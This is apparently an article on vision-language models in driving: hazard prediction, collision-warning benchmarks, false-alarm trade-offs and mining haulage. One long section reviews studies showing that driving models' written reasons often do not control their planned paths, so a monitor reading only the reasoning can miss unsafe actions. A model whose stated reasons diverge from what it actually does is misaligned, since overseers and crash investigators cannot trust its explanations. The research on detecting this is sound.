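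Predictions in metres are harder still. In *STRIDE-QA*, Ishihara, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) showed models four images taken half a second apart and asked for the distance and direction of a marked road user up to three seconds ahead. General-purpose models, including GPT-4o, scored close to zero on the consistency of their predictions over time. Models the researchers trained on such questions reached 28%. Neither study included a conventional predictor, but a tracker with a lidar measurement already has the distance and speed, and can make a first estimate by multiplying the speed by the time ahead and adding the result to the distance.

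### A wave with a child behind it

Suppose a man at the kerb waves an approaching car on, while a child stands half hidden behind him.

A conventional system that detects both the man and the child tracks them as two stationary objects near the road. It might predict a 30% chance that the man steps out and a 10% chance that the child does. If the two act independently, the chance that at least one of them enters the road is 1 − 0.7 × 0.9, or 37%, so the car slows down or stops. The system's data doesn't include the man's wave, so the car keeps waiting even as he continues to wave. This wastes time and may irritate the driver behind, but nobody gets hurt.

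A language model that interprets the wave correctly can improve on this. Bossen and colleagues distinguish a person's self-intention (what he plans to do) from his cross-intention (what he wants somebody else to do). The wave expresses the man's cross-intention, that the car should go, and implies that he will stay where he is. If his chance of stepping out falls to 5%, the combined chance falls to 1 − 0.95 × 0.9, or about 15%. About two-thirds of the remaining risk comes from the child. The wave gives no information about the child, and the man may not even know that the child is there, so the car should creep past, ready to brake.

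If the model misses the wave, as GPT-4o usually did in the JAAD clips, or mistakes it for a signal to stop, the car waits, just as the conventional one does. The dangerous mistake is to interpret the wave correctly and treat it as permission to drive without further checks, because the decision then no longer takes the child into account.

A correct answer can also be out of date by the time it arrives. GPT-6 Astra typically took 4.9 seconds per command in the Toyota, and a child running at 3 m/s covers almost 15 metres in that time. The conventional tracker therefore has to keep following the child while the model interprets the wave.

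## How do the models behave just before a collision?

Suppose the child behind the waving man runs into the road. A model can help only if it notices the danger from the images it already has and gives the right command before the deadline. Many studies of vision-language models and crashes test something easier, so it is worth keeping three tasks apart:

- Describing a crash afterwards. The model has the whole recording and says when, where and how the crash happened.
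- Noticing that a crash is about to happen. The model has only the images up to the present, and has to raise the alarm before the impact and otherwise stay silent.
- Choosing an action in time. The model has to brake, steer or carry on, early enough for the vehicle to carry out the command.

Success at one task doesn't imply success at another. A witness may describe a crash accurately to the police without having seen it coming.

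### Describing a crash from the whole clip

In the ACCIDENT challenge, a 2026 competition, entrants had to find the time, place and type of the collision in 2,027 clips from fixed traffic cameras, with no labelled real clips for training. The winning entry, *Multi-Stage VLM Pipeline for Zero-Shot Traffic Accident Understanding* (Tatematsu and Takahashi, 2026), used two general-purpose Qwen3-VL models as released. It identified the correct collision type, out of five, in 60% of the clips. Its timing score was 0.56 out of 1, roughly the score a system would get if it were one second off in every clip.

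The smaller of the two models took about 13 hours to process all the clips, an average of 23 seconds each. When Tatematsu and Takahashi switched on step-by-step reasoning in one experiment, the timing score fell from 0.42 to 0.06.

*Zero-Shot Traffic Accident Detection via a Coarse-to-Fine VLM-Tracking Pipeline* (Saha, Mannan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that took 40 to 90 seconds to process each clip on a data-centre chip. When the model was unsure, it tended to place the crash in the middle of the clip. It also sometimes reported a second vehicle in crashes that involved only one. Such systems could help someone sort through traffic footage, but they look for evidence both before and after the impact, and a system in a moving car would have only the footage from before it.

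### Telling a collision from ordinary driving

Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026), in *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*, tested whether models can tell collisions from ordinary driving. Their test set, Real-Collide, has 1,000 dashcam clips, half of them with a collision. Each model gives every clip a single score, and AUC here is the share of pairs, one collision clip and one normal clip, that the scores rank correctly. These three results all come from Real-Collide:

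| Model | Training on driving videos | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| XCLIP | None | 0.499 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Fine-tuned | 0.533 |
| VLAAD, a detector built on XCLIP | Trained to detect collisions | 0.766 |

XCLIP measures how well a text matches a video. It scored each clip against the sentence "a car accident is happening", and its scores were no better than chance. XCLIP dates from 2022 and can't answer questions, so this result is weak evidence about today's frontier models. LLaVA-NeXT dates from 2024. Its developers originally trained it on single images, but here it received 40 frames at once.

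XCLIP scored poorly even though its internal representation of the video already contained most of the relevant information. When Koran and colleagues left the model unchanged and trained only a small detector on that representation, the AUC rose to 0.743. The original score came from comparing the video with a sentence, which didn't extract that information.

Even the full detector ranks almost a quarter of the pairs wrongly. Some of its success may come from recognising the type of footage, because two of Real-Collide's four sources supplied only collision clips, and one of these consists of videos filmed from trucks. The clips can include the impact itself, so the test doesn't show whether the detector would have warned of a collision beforehand. When the researchers fed its score to a driving policy in a simulator, collisions fell only from 1.65 to 1.61 per kilometre.

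### Warnings from live video

In *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention*, Cui, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on streaming video. The general-purpose models received one second of video at a time and had to either respond or stay silent. One task used dashcam videos of 100 accidents.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna had the best overall score of the 12 models. It gave a single warning within the correct period in 63 of the 100 accidents and none in the other 37. Its score rose from 56 to 75 out of 100 when the researchers also gave credit for early warnings, so in some of those 37 accidents it warned too early rather than not at all. Its warnings typically came 2.5 seconds after they were due, and a car at 50 km/h travels 35 metres in that time. The delay is measured in video time, so it doesn't include the time the model needed to compute its answer.

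Other models failed in different ways. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave three or more warnings in 53 of the accidents, while MMDuet2, which its developers had trained for live video, gave none. More images didn't necessarily help. Qwen3-VL-4B's score fell from 42 to 30 when Cui and colleagues doubled the rate from one image per second to two.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-VL-4B to give warnings. Its score rose from 42 to 88 with credit for early warnings, but only from 31 to 33 without it, so the model had mostly learned to warn sooner. Whether that is an improvement depends on how often it would warn on a safe drive. The accident task doesn't measure this, because it apparently contains no safe drives. MMDuet2 stayed silent and scored zero on it, although silence earned points on other tasks.

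A warning system also has to distinguish a threat to its own car from an accident in the next lane. In *BADAS*, Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues (2025) blame confusion between the two for excessive false alerts. Their predictor, also called BADAS, uses a video model with no language component. *Beyond the Beep* (2026), a paper on its successor, describes predicting one's own collision as harder than detecting accidents in general. It also reports that the original predictor takes 2.5 seconds to process each stretch of video, so leaving out language doesn't guarantee a fast answer.

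*Observe Before You Alert* (Wang, Li and Zhou, 2026) describes VLAlert, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to choose between silence, an alert and a third option, "observe". Choosing "observe" delays the warning and gives the model a different selection of recent frames at the next step. The paper compares VLAlert with an open version of BADAS and with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small general-purpose model used without further training.

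| | Dangerous videos with an alert | Alert seconds that were justified | Human takeovers with an alert in the last 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLAlert | 88.4% | 18.8% | 88.7% |
| Open BADAS | 88.2% | 18.4% | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 71.2% | 17.3% | 3.2% |

The last column covers 221 recordings in which a driver took over from a driver-assistance system. Gemini's fall from 71.2% to 3.2% suggests that its alerts depend heavily on the type of video and on how the researchers turn its output into an alert. A larger and newer model might do much better.

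All three systems score poorly in the middle column. The researchers labelled the seconds that needed an alert, usually because a dangerous event was less than five seconds away. Fewer than one in five of the seconds in which VLAlert raised an alert had this label. A further component groups these second-by-second decisions into fewer alerts for the driver. But 65% of the test videos contained a dangerous event, a far higher share than on an ordinary commute, so false alerts would outnumber justified ones by much more on real roads.

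### Ten recorded crashes

In 2025, a team at Clemson University tested two small general-purpose models, LLaVA-7B and MoE-LLaVA, on videos of ten real crashes. Five involved Teslas with driver assistance on, including one that failed to stop for an overturned truck. The other five involved human drivers in situations such as an unsafe U-turn or another car running a red light. The models received every fifth frame and had to choose whether to accelerate, brake, turn left, turn right or keep course.

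In the five videos with human drivers, LLaVA-7B detected the danger an average of 1.13 seconds before the human did, and MoE-LLaVA detected it 1.33 seconds before. The team concluded that the models made better decisions in crash situations than human drivers and existing automated systems.

The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Every video ended in a crash, so a model that told the car to brake in every frame would have looked very quick. The scoring was also generous. In the video with the overturned truck, LLaVA-7B got credit in the second of 35 frames for mentioning a truck ahead on the highway, ten frames before the moment the researchers considered ideal. In another Tesla video, it got credit for describing a road sign. The detection times also exclude the models' computing time, although the team names latency as their main limitation.

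Another problem is that the team's formula for scoring a response leaves no time for braking. It sets the last useful moment to act at d/v seconds, the time a car at speed v takes to cover the distance d to the crash site without slowing down. The Tesla in the truck video was travelling at about 25 m/s, so even hard braking would have taken more than 3.5 seconds and about 46 metres. Taken literally, the formula gives a perfect score to a command that arrives at the moment of impact.

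The experiment tests the choice of action, but it uses recordings, sets no deadline, and includes no drives where braking would have been wrong.

### A pedestrian behind a parked vehicle

*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (Luo, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better test of whether models choose the right action in time. The test used two driving-trained models, AutoVLA and ReCogDrive, and LAW, an end-to-end driving policy without a language model, so the results don't apply to general-purpose models.

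The researchers rebuilt real streets in a simulator and added a parked vehicle with a pedestrian behind it. The car was travelling at about 14 km/h, and the pedestrian came into view 1.1 to 2 seconds before it would have reached her. Each scene also had a version with the same parked vehicle but no pedestrian, in which the car should have driven on. After each round of training, they checked where the model still failed and generated more scenes of that kind for the next round.

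These are the open-loop results on 200 pairs of scenes before and after five rounds:

| Model | Plans that avoid the pedestrian | Braking response | Unnecessary braking | Progress without a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, before | 26.1% | 9.0% | 0.0% | 75.1% |
| AutoVLA, after | 57.9% | 11.5% | 1.3% | 91.4% |
| ReCogDrive, before | 39.0% | 4.5% | 0.1% | 88.4% |
| ReCogDrive, after | 76.5% | 18.5% | 0.1% | 73.3% |
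| LAW, before | 96.7% | 3.5% | 100% | 11.3% |
| LAW, after | 79.1% | 55.0% | 0.6% | 87.2% |

"Braking response" is the share of pairs in which the planned path was at least a metre shorter when the pedestrian appeared than in the twin scene. This share remained low in both driving-trained models, which improved mainly by learning to slow down before reaching the parked vehicle, as a careful human driver would. The measure is strict because it uses only the first image in which the pedestrian is visible, but an emergency may not leave time for many more.

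LAW's first row shows why a collision score needs a second measure. Before training, LAW avoided almost every pedestrian because it hardly moved. Luo and colleagues produced the same effect in ReCogDrive by leaving scenes without a pedestrian out of its training. The share of plans that avoided the pedestrian rose to 94.4%, but progress in the twin scenes fell to 22.4%. The rate of unnecessary braking was still only 5%, because it counts only plans that slow markedly in the first half-second. A developer could therefore report few collisions and little unnecessary braking for a car that drives very slowly past every parked van.

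Open-loop gains didn't always carry over to closed-loop simulation. AutoVLA hit the pedestrian in 36% of the scenes before any extra training and in 75% after the open-loop rounds. Two more rounds of closed-loop training cut this to 12%.

### The same scene with a real van

Luo and colleagues then had ReCogDrive control the speed of a Ford E-Transit van in an empty car park. They used a rope to pull a child-sized dummy on a wheeled board from behind a parked vehicle. They counted a run as a safe passage if the safety driver didn't have to brake.

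| Version of ReCogDrive | Safe passages in simulation | Safe passages with the van |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15% | 1 of 5 |
| After open-loop training | 43% | 4 of 5 |
| After further closed-loop training | 86% | 2 of 5 |

The version that did best in simulation came second on the van. With only five runs each, luck may explain part of these differences, but the simulator wasn't a dependable guide to which version to install. Luo and colleagues suggest that the closed-loop training concentrated on the first half-second of each plan and neglected the rest.

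ReCogDrive took about 0.8 seconds to compute each plan on the van. With the original version, the van was typically moving at 4 m/s when the dummy appeared, about 7.6 metres before their paths crossed. At that speed, the van travelled 3.2 metres in 0.8 seconds and needed roughly another metre to brake hard, so it had room to stop if the model reacted to the first image of the dummy. If the dummy appeared just after a computation had started, the delay could double, and the van would then need nearly all 7.6 metres to stop.

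The model typically slowed the van by only about 1 m/s after the dummy appeared. After open-loop training, it slowed the van by 1.7 m/s. The van was also already down to 2.9 m/s when the dummy came into view, which gave the model 3.6 seconds to respond instead of 1.9. None of the three versions brought the van to a full stop. In the five runs per version without a dummy, the van never stopped unnecessarily.

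Slowing down early works well for a parked van, because the van is a visible reason for caution. It helps much less when a hazard appears without such a clue, so the weak braking response matters more in those cases.

### Misses and false alarms

Any system that brakes when its estimate of danger passes a threshold has to balance two kinds of error. A lower threshold catches more real hazards but causes more false alarms. Suppose that missing a hazard costs M, that an unnecessary emergency stop costs F, and that the probability of a hazard is p. Braking has the lower expected cost when p · M is greater than (1 − p) · F, which means

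p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the car should brake as soon as the probability of a hazard exceeds 1%. This rule works only if a hazard is present in 1% of the cases where the model gives a probability of 1%. The glare tests by Mammen and colleagues give reason to doubt that.

A low threshold causes too many false stops because a car makes so many decisions. With a false-alarm chance of 0.1% per decision, a system that decides ten times a second would brake wrongly about 36 times an hour if the errors were independent. Real errors tend to come in clusters, because a shadow that looks like a pedestrian in one image usually still looks like one in the next. If each cluster lasted ten decisions, the same error rate would produce between three and four false stops an hour, each a second long, which is still more than passengers would accept.

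AutoVLA's 1.3% rate of unnecessary braking looks less reassuring at two plans a second, because it would mean more than 90 such plans an hour. These plans slowed the car too much but were not necessarily emergency stops. They came from scenes with a parked vehicle close to the car's path, so the rate on an open road could be lower.

Developers can require several alarms in a row before the car brakes. If each decision had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and these errors were independent, three in a row would occur about once in 28,000 hours. But clustered errors would trigger the brakes far more often, and waiting for two more decisions takes 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres. The rule also causes misses. If each decision has a 90% chance of detecting a real pedestrian, the first three will all detect the pedestrian only 73% of the time.

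A graded response avoids some of this trade-off. The car can ease off the accelerator even when the probability of danger is low, because doing so by mistake does little harm, and brake hard only when the probability is high. Easing off also leaves more time to check the scene again.

### When stopping is itself dangerous

The harm from a false alarm, F, depends on what is behind the car. Suppose a car doing 50 km/h brakes hard for a pedestrian who isn't there, and another car is following 10 metres behind. If the second driver takes 1.25 seconds to respond to the brake lights and then brakes equally hard, the second car is going about 32 km/h faster than the first when they collide. The difference would be greater with a lorry behind, because lorries usually need a longer distance to stop.

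A car can also be a hazard once it has stopped. If it stops on a level crossing, in a fast motorway lane or just beyond a blind bend, it is in the way of the next vehicle, and if it stops across a junction, it may block an ambulance. "If in doubt, stop" is therefore a poor rule for traffic, even though it suited the Corolla's empty car park. A model that orders an emergency stop needs to account for the road behind as well as the road ahead. ReCogDrive receives images only from the front camera, so another part of the car would have to supply information about the road behind.

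The tests with a parked vehicle don't measure the risk that needless braking poses to the driver behind, because nothing followed the van in the car park. The scenes without a pedestrian show only whether a model brakes for no reason.

### What a crash on a public road could show

These studies used recordings, simulators and a dummy on a closed site, so none put a language model in control during a real emergency on a public road. The recorded takeovers show when human drivers decided to intervene, but they don't prove that a crash would otherwise have followed.

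A crash investigation could provide stronger evidence, but only if it established what the model contributed. A language model in the car may only have been advising a faster system, or may not have been running at all. Investigators would need the images the model received, its output, the time that output reached the controls, and a record of any other system that braked or steered. Without these, they couldn't tell whether the model, the faster system or the brakes caused a late stop.

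## Do the reasons a model gives control what the car does?

If a car with a reasoning model crashes, its logs may contain a reason the model wrote just before the impact, such as "slow down for the cyclist ahead". Developers offer these reasons as a way to check decisions, debug them and investigate crashes. These uses depend on faithfulness, the degree to which a stated reason reflects what produced the action. If the car actually slowed because it had already been slowing for two seconds, the sentence about the cyclist will lead an engineer to look for the fault in the wrong place.

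A model's stated reason can fit the car's action without controlling it, because both may depend on the same images. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, points out that some models produce the text and the path from shared visual features, with no explicit link from one to the other. *ORION* (2025), the paper on a driving-trained model of the same name, shows scenes in which the planned path fits the stated reasoning, and presents this as evidence of "surprising interpretability", but the shared images could also explain the fit. To find out whether a reason controls the path, researchers have to change the reason and keep everything else the same.

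### Removing the reasoning

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, first trained a model with and without reasoning. They built DriveMind, a data set of about 50,000 moments from recorded human driving. Each moment includes camera images, the path the human took, and a text with the car's current speed, recent movement and next navigation point. It also includes reasoning that leads up to the human's path, which GPT-4.1 wrote with that path as part of its input.

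The researchers then trained several copies of Qwen2.5-VL 7B and left out different parts of the data each time. These are the scores out of 100 for plans covering three seconds:

| What the model worked with | Open-loop | Closed-loop |
|---|---|---|
| Images, motion and navigation data, reasoning | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| The same without reasoning | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| Motion and navigation data only | 92.9 | 92.5 |
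| Images and reasoning, no past movement | 82.8 | 87.9 |
| Images and reasoning, no motion or navigation data | 54.6 | 79.2 |

Removing the reasoning made almost no difference to the scores, while removing the motion and navigation data cut them sharply. Song and colleagues found the same pattern in two other models. They propose the "Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis", which holds that the reasoning is a by-product of training and the path comes mainly from the motion and navigation data. Rewarding a model for mentioning the relevant traffic lights, signs and road users didn't restore the link between its reasoning and its path.

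The third row also shows a weakness in the closed-loop test. A car without cameras can't stop for a pedestrian, yet it scores 92.5, so the test must rarely require it to. Song and colleagues concede that the high scores reflect a weak evaluation. Reasoning might matter more in a test where the car's recent movement is a poor guide to what it should do next.

Another test replaced the driving decision in the trained model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene. The scores stayed at 92.4 and 92.2, so the path can't have fully followed the new decision. It may still have shifted a little without affecting the scores, because the open-loop score counts a three-second plan as a miss only if it is more than 6 metres off at some point.

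The model failed more clearly when the researchers left its reasoning alone and added a small false sideways velocity to the motion data. In one scene, the car was waiting at a red light with pedestrians nearby. The model still correctly wrote that the car should stay where it was, but its planned path swerved sideways, which a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed.

### Editing the reasoning

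Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, measured how far the path itself moves. They tested four driving-trained models: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5. Each model first wrote its reasoning for a scene. The researchers edited that text, fed it back as if the model had written it, and had the model compute a new path from the same images and motion data. They made five kinds of edit:

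- Delete: remove the reasoning.
- Filler: replace it with the same number of meaningless tokens.
- Swap: insert the decision from another scene, such as "accelerate" in place of "slow down" for speed bumps.
- Rewrite: have another language model change the decision, for example from "nudge right" to "nudge left".
- Negate: use a fixed template to turn "stop for the pedestrian" into a statement that the path is clear and the car should proceed.

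Even a harmless change of wording can shift a path slightly, so the researchers also had each model plan from a paraphrase with the same meaning. They then calculated

effect = d(edit) − d(paraphrase)

where d is the average distance between the new path and the original one. Suppose that reversing the decision moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3. The effect is then 0.6 metres. An effect near zero means that the edit changed the path no more than a paraphrase did.

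These are the average effects in metres. For comparison, the last column shows how far the path moved when the researchers blanked the cameras. DriveLM and PhysicalAI-AV are the two sets of test scenes.

| Model and scenes | Delete | Filler | Swap | Rewrite | Negate | Blank cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 2.37 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 2.58 |
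| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3.28 |

For AutoVLA and ORION, removing the reasoning text or replacing it with nonsense had more effect than changing its meaning. Rewriting ORION's decision had no more effect than a paraphrase. Alpamayo 1.5 was the only model that responded clearly to all three changes of meaning, even though deleting its reasoning had hardly more effect than a paraphrase. A false reason can therefore push Alpamayo's path off course, but its usual reasons seem to add little to what the model gets from the images and motion data.

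Manalu and colleagues call the coupling weak because even the largest effect on Alpamayo 1.5 is less than a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras. I think that comparison is too harsh. Changing "nudge right" to "nudge left" should shift the path by perhaps a metre, whereas a car without cameras may miss a bend. Rewriting the decision moved the end of Alpamayo 1.5's path by about 2.1 metres on average, which is a large shift if a cyclist is alongside. A more serious problem is that these figures measure how far the path moved, but not whether it moved the way the edited reason required.

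### A stopped truck disappears

The researchers also removed objects from the images. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge right because a stopped truck was blocking the left side of its lane. For scenes like this, software outlined the object in every camera image, removed it along with its shadows and reflections, and filled the gap with plausible background. People then checked the results. With the truck gone, Alpamayo 1.5 planned again from scratch. It wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its planned path stayed about the same.

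If the truck had caused the first path, removing it should have changed the path. If the new reason had controlled the second path, the car should have moved left. The same path can't be a nudge both to the right and to the left, so at least one of the two explanations was wrong. An investigator who found either explanation in a crash log would have had a clear, plausible account of the car's behaviour but couldn't have told from the text whether it was true.

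Manalu and colleagues prepared 425 such cases for three of the models, and the new reasoning never treated the removed object as still present. So the text depended on the images, at least for the objects it named. The researchers don't report how often the path contradicted the new reasoning, so the truck example shows only that this can happen, not how common it is.

### Agreement between reason and path

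A car can do what the model wrote even if the written reasons don't control its path. In unedited DriveLM scenes, AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of the 202 cases where the model named left or right. Alpamayo 1.5's path did so in only 71 of 155 PhysicalAI-AV cases, about the rate expected by chance. But changing the meaning of the reasons hardly affected AutoVLA's path, while it did affect Alpamayo's. AutoVLA's reason and path probably agree because the same inputs, such as the navigation instruction, determine both.

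Alpamayo's low figure may also have a simpler cause in how the researchers judged direction. They looked at where the path ended, and on a road that bends left, a car that nudges right within its lane still ends up on the left. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) warn about this problem in *Drive the Thoughts*. They labelled 150 of Alpamayo 1.5's outputs by hand, and in 74 of the 100 with sound reasoning, the path matched the stated manoeuvre. Those manoeuvres included easy ones such as keeping in lane, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

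*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found similarly, in the CARLA simulator, that a model's reasoning can match its actions without its meaning controlling them. Close to a hazard, ORION's stated intention to speed up or slow down generally matched its actions better than Alpamayo's did. The researchers then took a piece of ORION's own reasoning that had made it slow down and inserted it throughout another drive. The inserted text shortened the distance ORION planned to travel over three seconds by an average of 0.44 metres. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and a string that just repeated the word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 metres, so the text's effect on the path did not come from its meaning.

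Alpamayo 1.5 drove in line with the meaning of the reasoning it was given. When the researchers inserted reasoning about a car ahead while the road was empty, the vehicle travelled 20 metres less than usual in 5.9 seconds. On another route, it got stuck in all four trials, and the model's reasoning included obstacles that weren't there, such as speed bumps and animals. When the researchers replaced that reasoning with an instruction to accelerate, the vehicle finished the route every time.

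Nguyen and colleagues treat the size of these effects as an upper limit, because CARLA's images look different from Alpamayo's training data and probably weaken the influence of its vision. The stuck car also shows that a car controlled by its stated reasons isn't always safer, since it can stop for an animal that exists only in the text.

### Training for faithful reasons

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. They compared Alpamayo models before and after reinforcement learning on 200 scenes and found that the path often improved while the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

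To train the driving model for faithfulness, a small vision-language model called Pinocchio served as a critic. It checked five links in each output: whether the scene description fit the image, whether the justification followed from the description, whether the decision, such as yielding, followed from the justification, whether the path matched the decision, and whether the path matched the justification. The driving model then earned rewards for consistent links and for staying close to the human driver's path.

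These results come from about 20,000 scenes on German roads, after training on American ones:

| Training | Outputs with all links consistent | Average distance from the human's path |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 27.7% | 6.12 m |
| With a reward for the path | 43.4% | 4.17 m |
| With rewards for the path and for consistency | 61.4% | 4.32 m |

The extra reward raised consistency by 18 percentage points and made the paths about 4% less accurate. That looks like a good trade, though the model may partly have learned to write outputs that Gemini 3.1 Pro grades highly, since Gemini both supplied the labels that trained Pinocchio and graded the final outputs. Gemini's labels did usually agree with those of human annotators.

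A model's explanation can also be consistent with the car's path without controlling it, as AutoVLA's lefts and rights show. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model could write a fully consistent explanation and still compute its path without using the text. Editing the trained model's reasons, as Manalu and colleagues did with other models, would test control more directly.

The researchers expected faithful reasoning to help most in rare situations, so they used image-editing software to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. In one, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield to a cyclist but steered without slowing down, while the new model braked. The new model's reasoning and path both responded properly, and for the same reason, in 7.6% of the scenes (about five), compared with 4.6% (about three) for Alpamayo. The difference could easily be luck. Counting the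 path alone, the new model responded in 32% of the scenes and Alpamayo in 15%. This is more encouraging, but the new model still failed to respond to about two-thirds of the hazards, and the test was open-loop.

### Taking the reasons from a rule-based planner

A rule-based planner is conventional software that chooses a path by applying fixed rules, so its internal records show what produced that path. In *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran three such planners in simulation, turned their records into text, and trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write the same kind of text followed by the path. The planners only supply training data, unlike in designs where a planner stays in the car and receives checked facts from a language model.

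In one training example, the car is moving at 4.3 m/s towards a red light. The first step records that the light is 11.6 metres away, that the planner's target gap is 12.9 metres, and that the car should therefore brake gently, at 0.28 m/s². The calculation repeats every half-second. Braking reaches 1.66 m/s² halfway through, and the car stops about a metre short of the light.

With three cameras, training on detailed records of this kind cut the average error over three seconds from 0.47 to 0.26 metres, and the share of plans that missed by a wide margin from 8.3% to 6.4%. With eight cameras, the error fell from 0.54 to 0.26 metres and the share of wide misses from 10.1% to 6.0%. Training on a shorter version of the text produced most of the same gains.

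Reasoning helped much more here than in DriveMind, perhaps because it described the car's motion in more detail. Much of GPT-4.1's text described the scene and a general intention. The planner's text lists the braking for each half-second, so in the red-light example it is almost the path in another form.

Gao and colleagues write that the reasoning is coupled to the motion "by construction". That is true of the planners, whose calculations produced the paths. The trained network, however, only learns to imitate both the text and the path, and could compute the path mainly from the images and motion data. Gao and colleagues don't report editing the text to see whether the path changes.

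The method also adds latency because reasoning makes answers longer. In the paper's examples, answers with detailed reasoning were about nine times as long as answers without any, and answers with short reasoning were roughly three to four times as long. The trained model can also miss the same things its teachers miss. Gao and colleagues tested it only on simulated data and did not let it drive.

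### Good driving with bad explanations

A weak link between a model's reasons and the car's actions makes those reasons less reliable as an explanation, but it doesn't by itself show that the car drives badly. A developer can reasonably use a network like *RT-VLA*'s student, whose language part doesn't steer, as long as the evidence for its safety comes from its driving rather than from what it writes.

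A mismatch between the manoeuvre a model states and the path it plans can warn of danger, even if it's unclear whether the model's stated reasons reflect how it chose the path. Yu and colleagues examined 100 outputs with sound reasoning. In 26 of them, the path didn't match the stated manoeuvre, and 7 of those paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched. A monitor that rejected every mismatch would have caught 7 of the 9 unsafe paths, but it would also have rejected 19 safe ones.

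The researchers had already set aside 50 of the 150 outputs, mostly because the reasoning described the scene wrongly. A car would have to filter out such outputs itself. The reasoning was sound in 40 of 52 cases of following another vehicle but in only 16 of 42 lane changes, so a monitor that relied on it would have the least sound reasoning to use in some of the harder manoeuvres. An investigator, too, could treat a logged reason only as a lead to check, for example by replaying the scene without the object it names.

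### Have researchers tested general-purpose models this way?

None of these studies edits the reasoning of a general-purpose model while it drives. Song and colleagues came closest when they put false sideways velocities in the motion data given to GPT-4o, which had no driving-specific training. GPT-4o still wrote correctly that its lane went straight ahead, but its path followed the false data. The end of the path moved by 2.55 metres on average, further than the false velocity alone would have carried the car. This shows that GPT-4o's reasoning and path can contradict each other, but not how much changing the reasoning would change the path.

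*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten driving-trained and three general-purpose models could identify which things in a scene affect the car's behaviour. The general-purpose models scored 2 to 34 percentage points higher than the driving-trained models built on the same language models, so training for driving can make a model worse at identifying causes. But among the models that produced both answers and driving paths, those with better answers didn't tend to produce better paths. The general-purpose models' higher scores therefore aren't evidence that their reasons would control a car.

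In *DrivingBench*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to act on its stated plan to ignore the colour of the cones, but nobody tested whether changing the plan would change the steering. Researchers could test this by inserting a false statement about which side of the cones the lane is on before the model writes its next command, then comparing that command with the original. The statement must come before the command because a reason written afterwards can't have influenced it.

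## What is different in a mine?

Almost all the tests so far took place on streets, in simulators or in empty car parks. In an open-pit mine, where trucks carry away ore dug from the surface, cameras provide less useful information, but the mine's operator controls almost everything that moves. Thousands of trucks already run in such mines without drivers. A vision-language model would therefore have to outperform an existing driverless system, which is harder than outperforming a tired driver on a night shift.

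### Roads without edges

Haul roads, which trucks use to get from the excavator to the dump, usually lack the kerbs, painted lines and buildings that a camera can pick out on a city street. Teng, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scenario Engineering for Autonomous Transportation* that the banks along a haul road are made of the same material as the road, so the boundary between them is hard to see. The layout also changes as digging advances, so maps soon go out of date.

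Many mines are in remote places with blizzards, sandstorms and heavy rain, and Teng and colleagues warn that such weather can make a system detect obstacles that aren't there. The trucks also raise dust. A truck close to an excavator often has only centimetres of clearance, and the excavator's arm may be swinging overhead.

A mine has fewer kinds of road user than a city, and its operator decides who may enter. The operator can also put a transmitter in every vehicle, lower the speed limit, rebuild a bad junction or stop all the trucks at once. A robotaxi company can do none of that on a public street. The operational design domain of a mining truck is therefore narrow, and the operator can enforce it.

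### How an autonomous haulage system works

In May 2025, the Chinese energy company Huaneng and its partners launched a fleet of 100 driverless electric trucks at the Yimin coal mine in Inner Mongolia. Watts reports in *World's first fleet of 100 5G-A autonomous electric mining trucks* that each truck carries 90 tonnes, can work at −40°C and has no cab. A fast mobile network connects the trucks to a Huawei cloud service, which keeps a shared map up to date and uses it to plan routes. The companies say the fleet is 120% as efficient as human-driven trucks.

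An autonomous haulage system consists of trucks, maps, communications and dispatch software. The dispatch software, or a person in a control room, assigns each truck a place to load, a place to dump and a route between them. The truck follows the route by satellite positioning and stops if its sensors detect something in the way. Trucks at Rio Tinto's mines in Western Australia, for example, follow predefined GPS courses and stop automatically when they detect an approaching passenger vehicle, according to *Implications of an autonomous truck incident* in Australia's Mining Monthly.

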